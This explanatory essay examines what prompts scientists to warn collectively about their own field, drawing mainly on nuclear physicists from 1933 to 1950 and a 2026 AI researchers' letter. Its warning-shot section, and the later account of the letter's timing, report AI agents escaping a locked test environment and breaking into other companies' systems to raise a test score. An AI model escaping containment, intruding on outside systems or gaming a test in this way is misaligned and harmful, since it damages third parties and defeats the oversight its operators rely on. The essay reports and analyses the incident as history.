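# What triggers scientists to warn collectively about their own field

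## What counts as a collective warning, and how to find its trigger

Scientists have several times jointly warned the public or a government that research in their own field could do serious harm. Nuclear physicists did so in the 1940s and 1950s, molecular biologists in the 1970s, virologists in the 2010s and, most recently, AI researchers. Some wrote private memos to ministers. Others published letters in journals, collected thousands of signatures on a petition, or called for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a class of experiments.

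It is usually easy to establish what these people feared, because they wrote it down, but much less clear why they spoke when they did and not two years earlier or later. The timing matters because if scientists speak together only after people have been hurt, their warning comes too late to prevent the first injuries. That is bearable when first accidents are small, but it is a poor way to learn about a technology whose first serious failure could be enormous, which is what many AI researchers fear about AI.

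### Who warns

A *collective warning* is a statement, petition, report or moratorium call in which several scientists jointly say that a line of work is dangerous. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems wrote of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun human ability to understand or control it. A single researcher who resigns and gives interviews does not meet the definition, even if that researcher is famous.

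An *own-field warning* is a collective warning by people who do the research or build the technology in question. *Pacing the Frontier* qualifies, since its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An appeal by climatologists about coal does not, because climatologists measure the effects of burning coal and have no hand in burning it. The difference bears on both timing and credibility. People inside a field tend to see a danger first, and they also have the most to lose by describing it, in funding, reputation and sometimes salary. So one might expect own-field warnings to be rarer than warnings from outside, and harder to dismiss as ignorance. (A cynic can still dismiss them as advertising, since a dangerous technology is also a powerful one.)

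A single case often includes several warnings. The *first statement* is the earliest, and is frequently private with few signatures. In 1973, for example, two biochemists wrote on behalf of a conference to the US National Academy of Sciences about the new technique of splicing DNA. A *mass statement* is a later, public warning with hundreds or thousands of signatures, such as the petition against nuclear tests that the chemist Linus Pauling began in 1957. People remember the mass statement, but historians who start from it will date the scientists' alarm too late.

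### Recognition, speech and harm

It is easy to confuse three dates: when scientists recognised a danger, when they spoke about it jointly, and when the harm occurred. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. In June 1945, seven scientists in Chicago signed a joint report against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima that August. Comparing only the last two dates would make the warning seem barely in time and hide the twelve years before it in which at least one physicist knew enough to worry.

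*Lead time* is the time from a warning to the first harm of the kind it described. For the Chicago report it was eight weeks. It is negative when the harm came first, as with Pauling's petition, which came about three years after fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Lead time depends on which warning is counted, so in a single case it can be positive for the first statement and negative for the mass statement. If the harm has never occurred, there is no lead time, whether precautions averted the danger or it was never real.

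A *warning shot* is a limited harm or near miss that shows that a much greater harm of the same kind is possible. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems to get a better test score. The damage was modest, but a system that can escape for such a trivial purpose might also escape for a worse one.

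Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" in more than one way. *What is a "warning shot"?* defines it as a dangerous event that sparks concern about advanced AI and may inspire strong measures against it. Some people extend the term to any AI-caused event that inspires concern. Neither definition is useful for studying reactions, because both count an event only if it causes concern. It is better to define the term by what the event reveals and leave open whether anybody took notice, since often nobody does. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* points out that a near miss can lead people to think either that they narrowly escaped or that nothing bad happened. Even a very harmful event may not lead to adequate prevention. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts the extra deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million and still classes the pandemic as a case in which no adequate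 preventive response followed.

### How to identify a trigger

The *trigger* of a warning is the event or finding without which the warning would not have been issued when it was. Scientists may have worried for a decade for many reasons, but the trigger explains why they issued a statement at that particular time. It may differ from the *stated reason*, which is the ground for concern that the signatories themselves give. For example, a recent event can prompt a group to write about a long-term danger in a letter that doesn't mention the event.

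The first step in finding the trigger is to date the first draft and rule out any event that came after it. Dates alone cannot confirm a trigger, since many things happen in the weeks before any letter. The next step is to read the drafts and private correspondence, which show when the authors began, what they were discussing at the time, and whether the text changed after the supposed trigger. Letters from the period are better evidence than memoirs, because people looking back on a famous petition tend to give it a tidier origin than it had.

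The date when organisers began gathering signatures is seldom reported, but it is especially useful because by then the text is mostly fixed and somebody has decided to publish. The last step is to ask whether the statement would have appeared when it did if the event had not happened. Nobody can observe the answer, but the earlier steps narrow the possibilities, and so does comparison with similar events. If a similar event the year before produced no letter, this event alone is a weak explanation.

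A collective warning can closely follow an event that didn't trigger it. Suppose eleven chemists meet at a conference in March and agree that a new pesticide will build up in groundwater. They circulate a draft letter in April, start collecting signatures on 5 May, and plan to publish on 14 June, the opening day of their society's annual meeting. On 7 June a tank at a pesticide factory bursts and kills the fish in a nearby river. The letter appears a week later with 400 names, and every newspaper reports that chemists have spoken out after the spill. The letter did follow the spill, but it would have come out on the same day, in nearly the same words, without it.

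Different details would change the conclusion. If 250 of the 400 had signed after 7 June, the spill would explain much of the letter's size, but not its existence. If the organisers had given up in May for lack of support and revived the project on 8 June, the spill would be the trigger, even though the text was older. An old draft therefore shows that the concern came first, but not what led the scientists to publish it.

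The letter *Pacing the Frontier* is a real case that follows the same pattern. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. The agents reached at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, placed the letter "in the wake of" the breach and wrote that the incident appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies.

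The same article contains a rival explanation. In June the AI company Anthropic had argued in published research that its models already wrote most of its code and that the world had no tools for pacing the acceleration. The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, described the letter as building directly on that argument. *Pacing the Frontier* gives the approaching automation of AI research as its reason and does not mention the breach. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many signatories probably signed out of a general unease with many sources.

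The signatories' own explanations point the same way but don't settle the question. Zvi Mowshowitz collected a number of them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Most concern the speed of progress or the pressure of competition; one OpenAI employee cites "recent events". When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own June research. Silence about the breach is weak evidence, however. Mowshowitz observes that the letter is deliberately ambiguous so that people with different fears could all sign it. There was also an obvious reason not to dwell on OpenAI's accident, since the letter needed signatures from OpenAI's leadership.

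The signatories also didn't all sign at once. The count rose from 1,134 in The Next Web's headline to 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote, a day after publication. People who add their names to a published letter are responding partly to the letter and to the colleagues already on it, so their reasons are poor evidence of what moved the organisers. The date on which the organisers began to collect names would be better evidence than any number of signatories' comments.

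### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have spent forty years studying the related question of why governments suddenly attend to problems they have long known about. John Kingdon introduced the term *focusing event* in a 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda. He argued that statistics and routine reports are often not enough to draw attention to a problem until there is a crisis, a disaster or a powerful symbol, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*. In 1997 Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event more precisely, as a sudden and relatively rare event that causes harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm must affect, or be able to affect, a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

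Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also draw intense attention, but policy often doesn't change afterward. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom makes change possible, and that change tends to come after experience of a problem has accumulated. They contrast focusing events with *indicators*, measurements that build up gradually in fields such as public health, but find no sharp line between the two. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, for example, case counts rose so fast that they came as a shock.

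This theory is about governments, so it needs some care when applied to scientists. Specialists may learn nothing new from an accident that surprises legislators. But after the accident, people will read a letter they would have ignored a month earlier, so a focusing event can prompt scientists to speak without changing their view of the danger.

Kingdon's second idea, the *policy window*, describes that opportunity. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Three streams of activity run largely independently of one another: problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts and officials develop, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A window is a brief chance for *policy entrepreneurs* to join these streams. Policy entrepreneurs are people who invest time and money in getting an issue onto the agenda.

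Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that a solution may have to exist before policymakers start to care about a problem, because attention moves on too quickly for one to be developed afterwards, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. Advocates may therefore prepare a proposal and wait for a suitable problem to attach it to, a tactic that The Evaluation Exchange describes in *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*. Scientists who finished a warning letter and held it until a suitable event would be using the same tactic. The event would trigger the letter's release, but the concern behind it may be years old.

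Almost any letter follows some piece of news, so one can always call the news a window of opportunity. That explanation is informative only where there is evidence that the organisers waited for the moment or hurried to use it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Whether a warning can do any good depends partly on how far the technology has developed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that the consequences of a young technology are hard to predict, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is apparent, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car, whose design manufacturers could easily have changed in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Late change is difficult as much for political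 reasons as for technical ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

Scientists who warn early can still change the course of the technology, but they must rely on conjecture and risk ridicule. If they wait for good evidence, the industry will already be there. Researchers can partly escape this dilemma because they may understand a hazard years before the public does. A warning about their own field is one of the few ways to share that knowledge while the technology is still easy to change, but something has to move them to speak in that interval.

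### Three candidate triggers

One possible trigger is *demonstrated harm*, where scientists speak because people, animals or property have already suffered the kind of damage they describe. If that is the usual trigger, lead times should be mostly negative, and the early drafts should describe many victims.

Another trigger is *a rival state's progress*. If this is the trigger, we would expect scientists to draft the warning after news, or fear, of what the other side can do, and to send the first statement privately to their own government, since publicity would help the rival. The same report of foreign progress may lead one group to ask for restraint on both sides and another to ask for a faster programme at home. General complaints about competition are different. *Pacing the Frontier* gives competitive pressure as a reason why no company or country slows down alone, but it mentions no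 particular advance by a rival.

The last trigger is *a public event*, meaning a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The sign of this trigger is a statement that follows within days or weeks, from people who learned little new from the event.

These candidate triggers overlap in practice. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans saw both a rival's progress and a public spectacle. Comparing earlier episodes can help to separate the two. *Warning Shots* recounts that most Americans were already vaguely aware of the Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile test of that August, but that none of these had registered deeply. The rival had been advancing for years, and the new element was a satellite that everyone heard about at once. An accident is usually both a harm and a news story, so a similar comparison is to check whether anyone organised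 a letter after earlier harm of the same kind that specialists knew about but newspapers did not. The trigger may also be none of the three. Scientists sometimes learn, for example, that a dangerous experiment has just become feasible before any victim, rival or newspaper has drawn attention to it.

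## Rival states: physicists and the bomb, 1933 to July 1945, and the hydrogen bomb

Between 1933 and 1950, nuclear physicists worried first about Nazi Germany and then about the Soviet Union. Fear of Germany led a few of them to ask their colleagues to keep their research secret, and then to ask the US government to take up the research that led to the atomic bomb. After Germany surrendered, some of the same people urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The first Soviet atomic test then divided physicists over whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

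### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had just fled to England from the Nazis, imagined a chain reaction. If an atom struck by a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) gave off two neutrons, those could strike two more atoms, and the reaction would multiply. Szilard took out a patent, then the only way a scientist could control the use of an idea. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret because of a small chance that it could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

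In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected that he wanted the patent for money. Szilard had foreseen that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action", a difficulty Collingridge described 45 years later.

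News that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission, reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

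On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He said that fission might lead to bombs if it released more than one neutron, and that he might cable later to propose holding back publication. A letter from Fermi two days later didn't mention secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. Joliot's group concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the finding that fission does release neutrons.

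The Columbia physicists had just discovered the same thing. Szilard later recalled thinking that night that the world "was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent off their papers the next day anyway, but Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them.

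At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the Paris group and proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Experiments would continue, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy was possible.

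Joliot refused. His group first replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news release had already credited the Washington physicists with the discovery. The release was mistaken, as the Washington physicists had seen a different and harmless emission of neutrons. Weart found several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open international science, and his group expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs and needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Even if everyone did, they thought, copies of the papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

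On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, which Szilard had tried to keep from being published. In Germany, one physicist then wrote to the education ministry about uranium, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. The publication thus helped to start the German research that Szilard feared. A British physicist also alerted his government.

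Fear of Germany was not enough to trigger the campaign. Hitler had been in power for two years when Szilard's 1935 proposal failed, but few people then believed in a chain reaction. Most of the people he approached with his 1939 proposal agreed to it within about three weeks. By then an experiment had made the danger plausible, and Germany had just shown that it would seize a neighbour. The two events came too close together to tell which mattered more.

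### From warning to racing

Szilard next turned to the government. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein (1939) signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he and Szilard had worked on together. Einstein cited the work of Joliot, Fermi and Szilard, called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action", and warned that Germany might build a bomb. Only he signed the letter, so it isn't strictly a collective warning, but it shows how easily a warning about a rival's weapon becomes a case for getting it first. The letter led to a government committee on uranium, which did little at first but was the beginning of the American bomb programme.

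Meanwhile, Szilard slowly revived his secrecy plan. In early 1940 he withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and pressed Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague asked him to comply. German physicists later got carbon's absorption wrong and abandoned it for a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

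In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen American papers on fission, and within weeks it controlled all of them. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such thing six months earlier. Since then Germany had defeated France, which did more than Szilard's arguments to persuade American physicists that secrecy was necessary. They imposed it on themselves a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

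### After the German threat

Virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, according to Peter Galison and Barton Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989). The best-known exception is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that he joined to prevent a Nazi victory and was shocked in March 1944 to hear General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

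Rotblat's account of why he left may be too simple. He did not tell it publicly until 1985, and he admitted to leaving out personal matters. According to Alex Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was partly pushed out of the project. Rotblat had refused to give up Polish nationality, and the head of the British mission had diplomatic reasons to remove members who were not British. Replying to Wellerstein, the historian Stan Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark, which he says makes the news about Germany a better explanation than the remark.

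Whatever his reasons, Rotblat left Los Alamos without warning anyone. The security chief forbade him to discuss them, so his colleagues never had to respond. Rotblat later asked why others who had joined because of Germany didn't leave too. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral worries.

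The government also did not treat Germany's defeat as a reason to stop work on the bomb. In March 1945 Groves recorded agreeing with a senior official that defeating Germany would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Nina Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes minutes from May 1943 in which planners already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target.

### The Franck Report

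The first joint dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, which had done much of the early work on reactors. On 4 June 1945, four weeks after Germany surrendered, the physicist James Franck formed a committee there to consider the bomb's political consequences. Its report of 11 June carried seven names: Franck, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted it and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

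*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that the American lead could not last. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and a country covering a fifth of the world's land would surely find uranium. American industry could build more bombs than anyone else, but a larger stockpile wouldn't prevent a surprise attack, and the United States was especially vulnerable because so much of its industry and population was packed into a few cities. The report concluded that the only real protection was an international agreement with inspections, or dispersing the cities.

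The committee argued that an agreement required trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. If any agreement was hopeless, it said, the United States should reveal nothing for as long as possible, because the race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in 1949.

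The Franck Report argues almost entirely from American security. It says that part of its case is independent of any humanitarian considerations, presumably because the scientists were trying to persuade the Secretary of War. It explains their change of heart by saying that fear of Germany had been the "compelling reason" for building the bomb so fast, and a military censor inked out the sentence that followed.

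The worry behind the report began before Germany surrendered, so the surrender alone does not explain it. Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control in 1944. Younger scientists in Chicago held discussions that year, despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. Szilard wrote a memo for Roosevelt in March 1945, while Germany was still fighting, but Roosevelt died before seeing it.

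The more immediate prompt was news of the Interim Committee, which the Secretary of War had set up to advise on atomic policy. Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, told senior staff about it at the beginning of June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), he passed on its conclusion that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Byers believes that he told them only that the committee existed. The scientists' report fits her version better, since it welcomes the committee's creation and treats a surprise attack as one option among several, though tact would have led them to much the same wording. In either case, the trigger was learning that officials were deciding the matter and might listen. Germany's defeat had removed the strongest objection to speaking.

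Compton forwarded the report with a note suggesting that it needed little attention. Four days later a panel of four leading physicists (Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos) replied that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

### The poll and the petition

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, another senior figure at the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed five options to members of their groups, who each chose one and put its number in an envelope. Daniels counted 150 votes (*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, 1945).

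| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest with fewest American military losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
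| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The result depends on what "a military demonstration in Japan" means. If it meant dropping the bomb on a small military target, 61% voted to begin with an attack on Japan. If it meant a harmless explosion that Japanese commanders would see, 83% wanted a demonstration first. Under either reading, one could say that 87% accepted full use of the bomb if Japan didn't surrender, or that 85% rejected its immediate use in the most effective way. Gizmodo's *Take the same ethics poll* quotes the writer J. F. Ptak's remark that the figures seemed to suit whoever was citing them. But few voters opposed all military use, so the Franck committee was more cautious than most of its colleagues.

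Szilard meanwhile circulated a petition to President Truman, which was also signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Howard Gest, who signed it there, describes it in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* as a statement about moral responsibility. Szilard thought it important for many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bomb at that stage of the war. The petition was therefore partly for posterity, which helps to explain why it made a moral argument, unlike the strategic one in the Franck Report.

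### Why Chicago and not Los Alamos

Germany's defeat removed the rival for both laboratories at once, so it can't explain why the Met Lab dissented more than Los Alamos. Byers points to workload. The Met Lab had solved its main problems by 1944, and its staff had begun to think about the postwar future of atomic energy. Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs. Richard Feynman, who worked there, said years later that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

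The two groups may also have known different things about Germany. Groves was convinced by early December 1944 that there was no German bomb, but according to Norris he tried to limit who knew so that the scientists would keep working. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the European war. Fear of a rival can evidently persist for months after the rival has stopped competing if officials have a reason not to correct it.

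Chicago also had Szilard and Franck, whose determination may explain part of the difference, though with only two laboratories to compare, it is hard to say how much. Still, the Los Alamos scientists who told Rotblat they would debate the bomb's use after the first test were putting the discussion off until 16 July, three weeks before Hiroshima. Many of them joined the campaign for international control after the bombing.

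### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a larger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is how much an aircraft or ship can carry. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942. In September 1945 the four-man panel that had endorsed the bombing of Japan advised against building this weapon. Compton wrote that its members would rather lose a war than win one by using it.

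That resolve faded as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on the hydrogen bomb, and Compton soon changed his mind as well. Other critics kept quiet, and the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who often complained about government secrecy, chose not to print speculation about the hydrogen bomb in case it encouraged the Soviets to build one. But very little work on the weapon was going on, and for more than two years leading scientists neither pushed hard for it nor fought it.

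In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from a Soviet atomic test the month before. The test shocked Washington, but physicists had been predicting a Soviet bomb within about five years of Hiroshima. It was therefore a focusing event for politicians more than it was news to scientists, although the associate director of Los Alamos admitted that the laboratory had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952.

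Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington and told a powerful senator that the Soviets might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb. They had no direct evidence, but they reasoned that a leading Soviet physicist was an expert on the light elements, and that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to skip to the next weapon. Teller wrote to colleagues that if the Soviets got there first, "our situation will be hopeless".

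The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chairman. Nine days before he signed their report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. Galison and Bernstein attribute much of his change of mind to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who objected on moral grounds from the start.

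The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of building a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even but unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Six members wrote that the bomb "should never be produced", since its only use would be to destroy vast areas and it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted American restraint to depend on a Soviet promise. They thought the United States could probably detect a test if the Soviets cheated. Both groups argued that if the Soviets did build a hydrogen bomb, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

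The committee's critics had good replies. Senator Brien McMahon asked why it was worse to burn 1,000 square miles with one bomb than with 143 smaller ones. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". The committee's members also never explained why they had accepted slow work on the same bomb for almost three years.

The Soviet test triggered the committee's report only indirectly. It led to a demand for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which forced the members to take a clear position on the weapon after they had been able to leave their views vague. The test changed nothing about the bomb itself, and the reasons the committee gave for its position were about the weapon's destructiveness.

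Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Four days later, according to Papers Past's *Hydrogen Bomb*, a contemporary newspaper report, twelve physicists led by Hans Bethe published a protest. "No nation has the right to use such a bomb," they wrote, and they asked the United States to promise never to use it first. They did not ask the government to stop building it. The physicists were warning about their own field, since nine of the twelve had held leading posts in the wartime bomb project, as a list in the papers of Szilard and Bethe (1950) shows.

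### When a rival silences scientists

Bethe could have spoken earlier, but he had not wanted a public debate in the autumn because he feared it would push the Soviets into a race. Szilard and Compton's brother Karl also opposed an open discussion, for their own reasons, and Truman barred government scientists from talking. After the announcement, Oppenheimer (1950) complained in *Fateful Decision* that officials had based their decision on secret facts that would have been little use to an enemy. But the scientists' silence was partly their own choice. As long as a project is secret, warning the public about it also informs the rival. Truman's announcement removed that objection, but it also settled the question the physicists most wanted to be heard on. This is why the Franck Report and the committee's 1949 report were both private, and the public statement came after the decision.

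The government made further discussion harder. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission ordered its staff and consultants not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of hydrogen weapons. Physics Today's *H-bomb talk restricted* (1950) reports that about 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* were destroyed because of an article by Bethe, although the editor said some of the offending information was already in print.

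Whether physicists called for restraint or for more weapons depended a good deal on who they thought was ahead. During the war they feared that Germany might be ahead, and almost none of them objected to building the bomb. The Franck committee believed that the United States led by years, so it could present restraint as a way of keeping that lead. In 1949 advocates of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviets might be winning, while the advisory committee thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The 1949 evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody then knew much about Soviet progress and people may have chosen the estimate that suited their view. Compton's refusal in 1945 to win a war with a hydrogen bomb had little to do with who was ahead.

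It also mattered who the rival was. Professor Kirtley F. Mather said in February 1950 that some scientists with grave doubts about the atomic bomb had worked on it only because Germany might build one first, and that they felt no such pressure about Russia. He said the commission was struggling to recruit people for the hydrogen bomb. That reluctance didn't always last, and Bethe began thermonuclear work that summer. In 1951 a new design made the bomb look feasible, and Bethe's attitude changed. He later explained in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the record of the hearing that cost Oppenheimer his security clearance, that if such weapons were possible, "we should have that first and as soon as possible".

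## Harm already done: the nuclear appeals of August 1945 to 1963

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. By the end of October, scientists who had built the bombs were lobbying Congress through their own national organisation. In the 1950s, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests set off more warnings, which grew from a manifesto with eleven signatures to a petition with more than nine thousand. All these appeals came after bombs had killed or injured people, but most were about a much larger disaster that had not happened.

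### The scientists' movement of autumn 1945

Before August 1945 only a minority of the bomb project's scientists had tried to influence how the government used their work. After the bombings, scientists formed groups at most of the major laboratories (Drueding 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). About 200 people, or 90% of the scientists at the Met Lab, joined the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists' printed and near-print material records, 1945-1959*. The groups agreed that there was no lasting secret, because other countries could repeat the physics, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. The Franck Report had argued much the same in June 1945.

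Scientists said almost nothing in public for two months after Hiroshima, so the bombing explains why so many joined the campaign but not when they went public. Szilard later wrote that the War Department had asked them "to exercise the greatest possible reserve". The government had already lifted some of the secrecy on 12 August, when it published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project. The report didn't start a public campaign, but it made one possible by giving scientists facts they could legally discuss. General Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission would face "severe penalties under the Espionage Act", according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*.

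The campaign began when two members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, drafted by the War Department, on 3 October. It proposed a commission with custody of all uranium ores, plants and technical information, and with power over any research that involved splitting atoms. Breaking its security rules could bring ten years in prison, or thirty if the offender meant to endanger the country. Drueding points out that the bill neither required nor barred officers in the top posts, so it was not an open attempt to establish military control. Scientists at the Met Lab nevertheless expected an army man to run the commission with a navy man as deputy.

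Szilard brought copies to Chicago around 9 October, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening. Within a week several scientists were working from an informal headquarters in a Washington hotel. The House committee had closed its hearings after one day, but the scientists' protests led it to hold a second. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. By 31 October people from every major laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

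The bill thus triggered the public campaign, although the groups already existed. News of the Interim Committee had a similar effect in June, when scientists learned that officials were about to make a decision and might still listen. The scientists also had a personal stake, because the bill threatened to keep them under wartime secrecy permanently. But according to Drueding, they objected most to the bill's lack of any allowance for a future international agreement. One Oak Ridge physicist said that a foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans "are getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

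The project's leaders mostly stayed out of the movement. Of 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill, which angered many of their juniors. Scientists at Los Alamos were the most willing to wait. They had been free to discuss their work with one another during the war, and they trusted Oppenheimer's assurance that he was improving the bill. In Chicago and Oak Ridge the army had kept information in separate compartments, and scientists there were far more suspicious of it.

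Truman withdrew his support for the bill as opposition grew, and on 20 December Senator McMahon introduced a substitute, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act put nuclear weapons under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, credits the scientists with pushing the argument that defeated the first bill, which was that it gave the military too much power. But as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, Congress added stricter secrecy rules, and the final act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States.

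The scientists' larger goal was international control, but negotiations on it at the United Nations ended in deadlock. Their success at home came on a question that Congress had to settle anyway, with a bill already before it. The Federation of American Scientists had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. Drueding writes that financial and political troubles, including accusations of communist sympathies, had essentially shut the movement down by 1950. The equivalent British association fared worse. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that once Britain decided to build its own bomb, the association's well-connected vice-presidents vetoed almost any statement against nuclear weapons.

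### Castle Bravo

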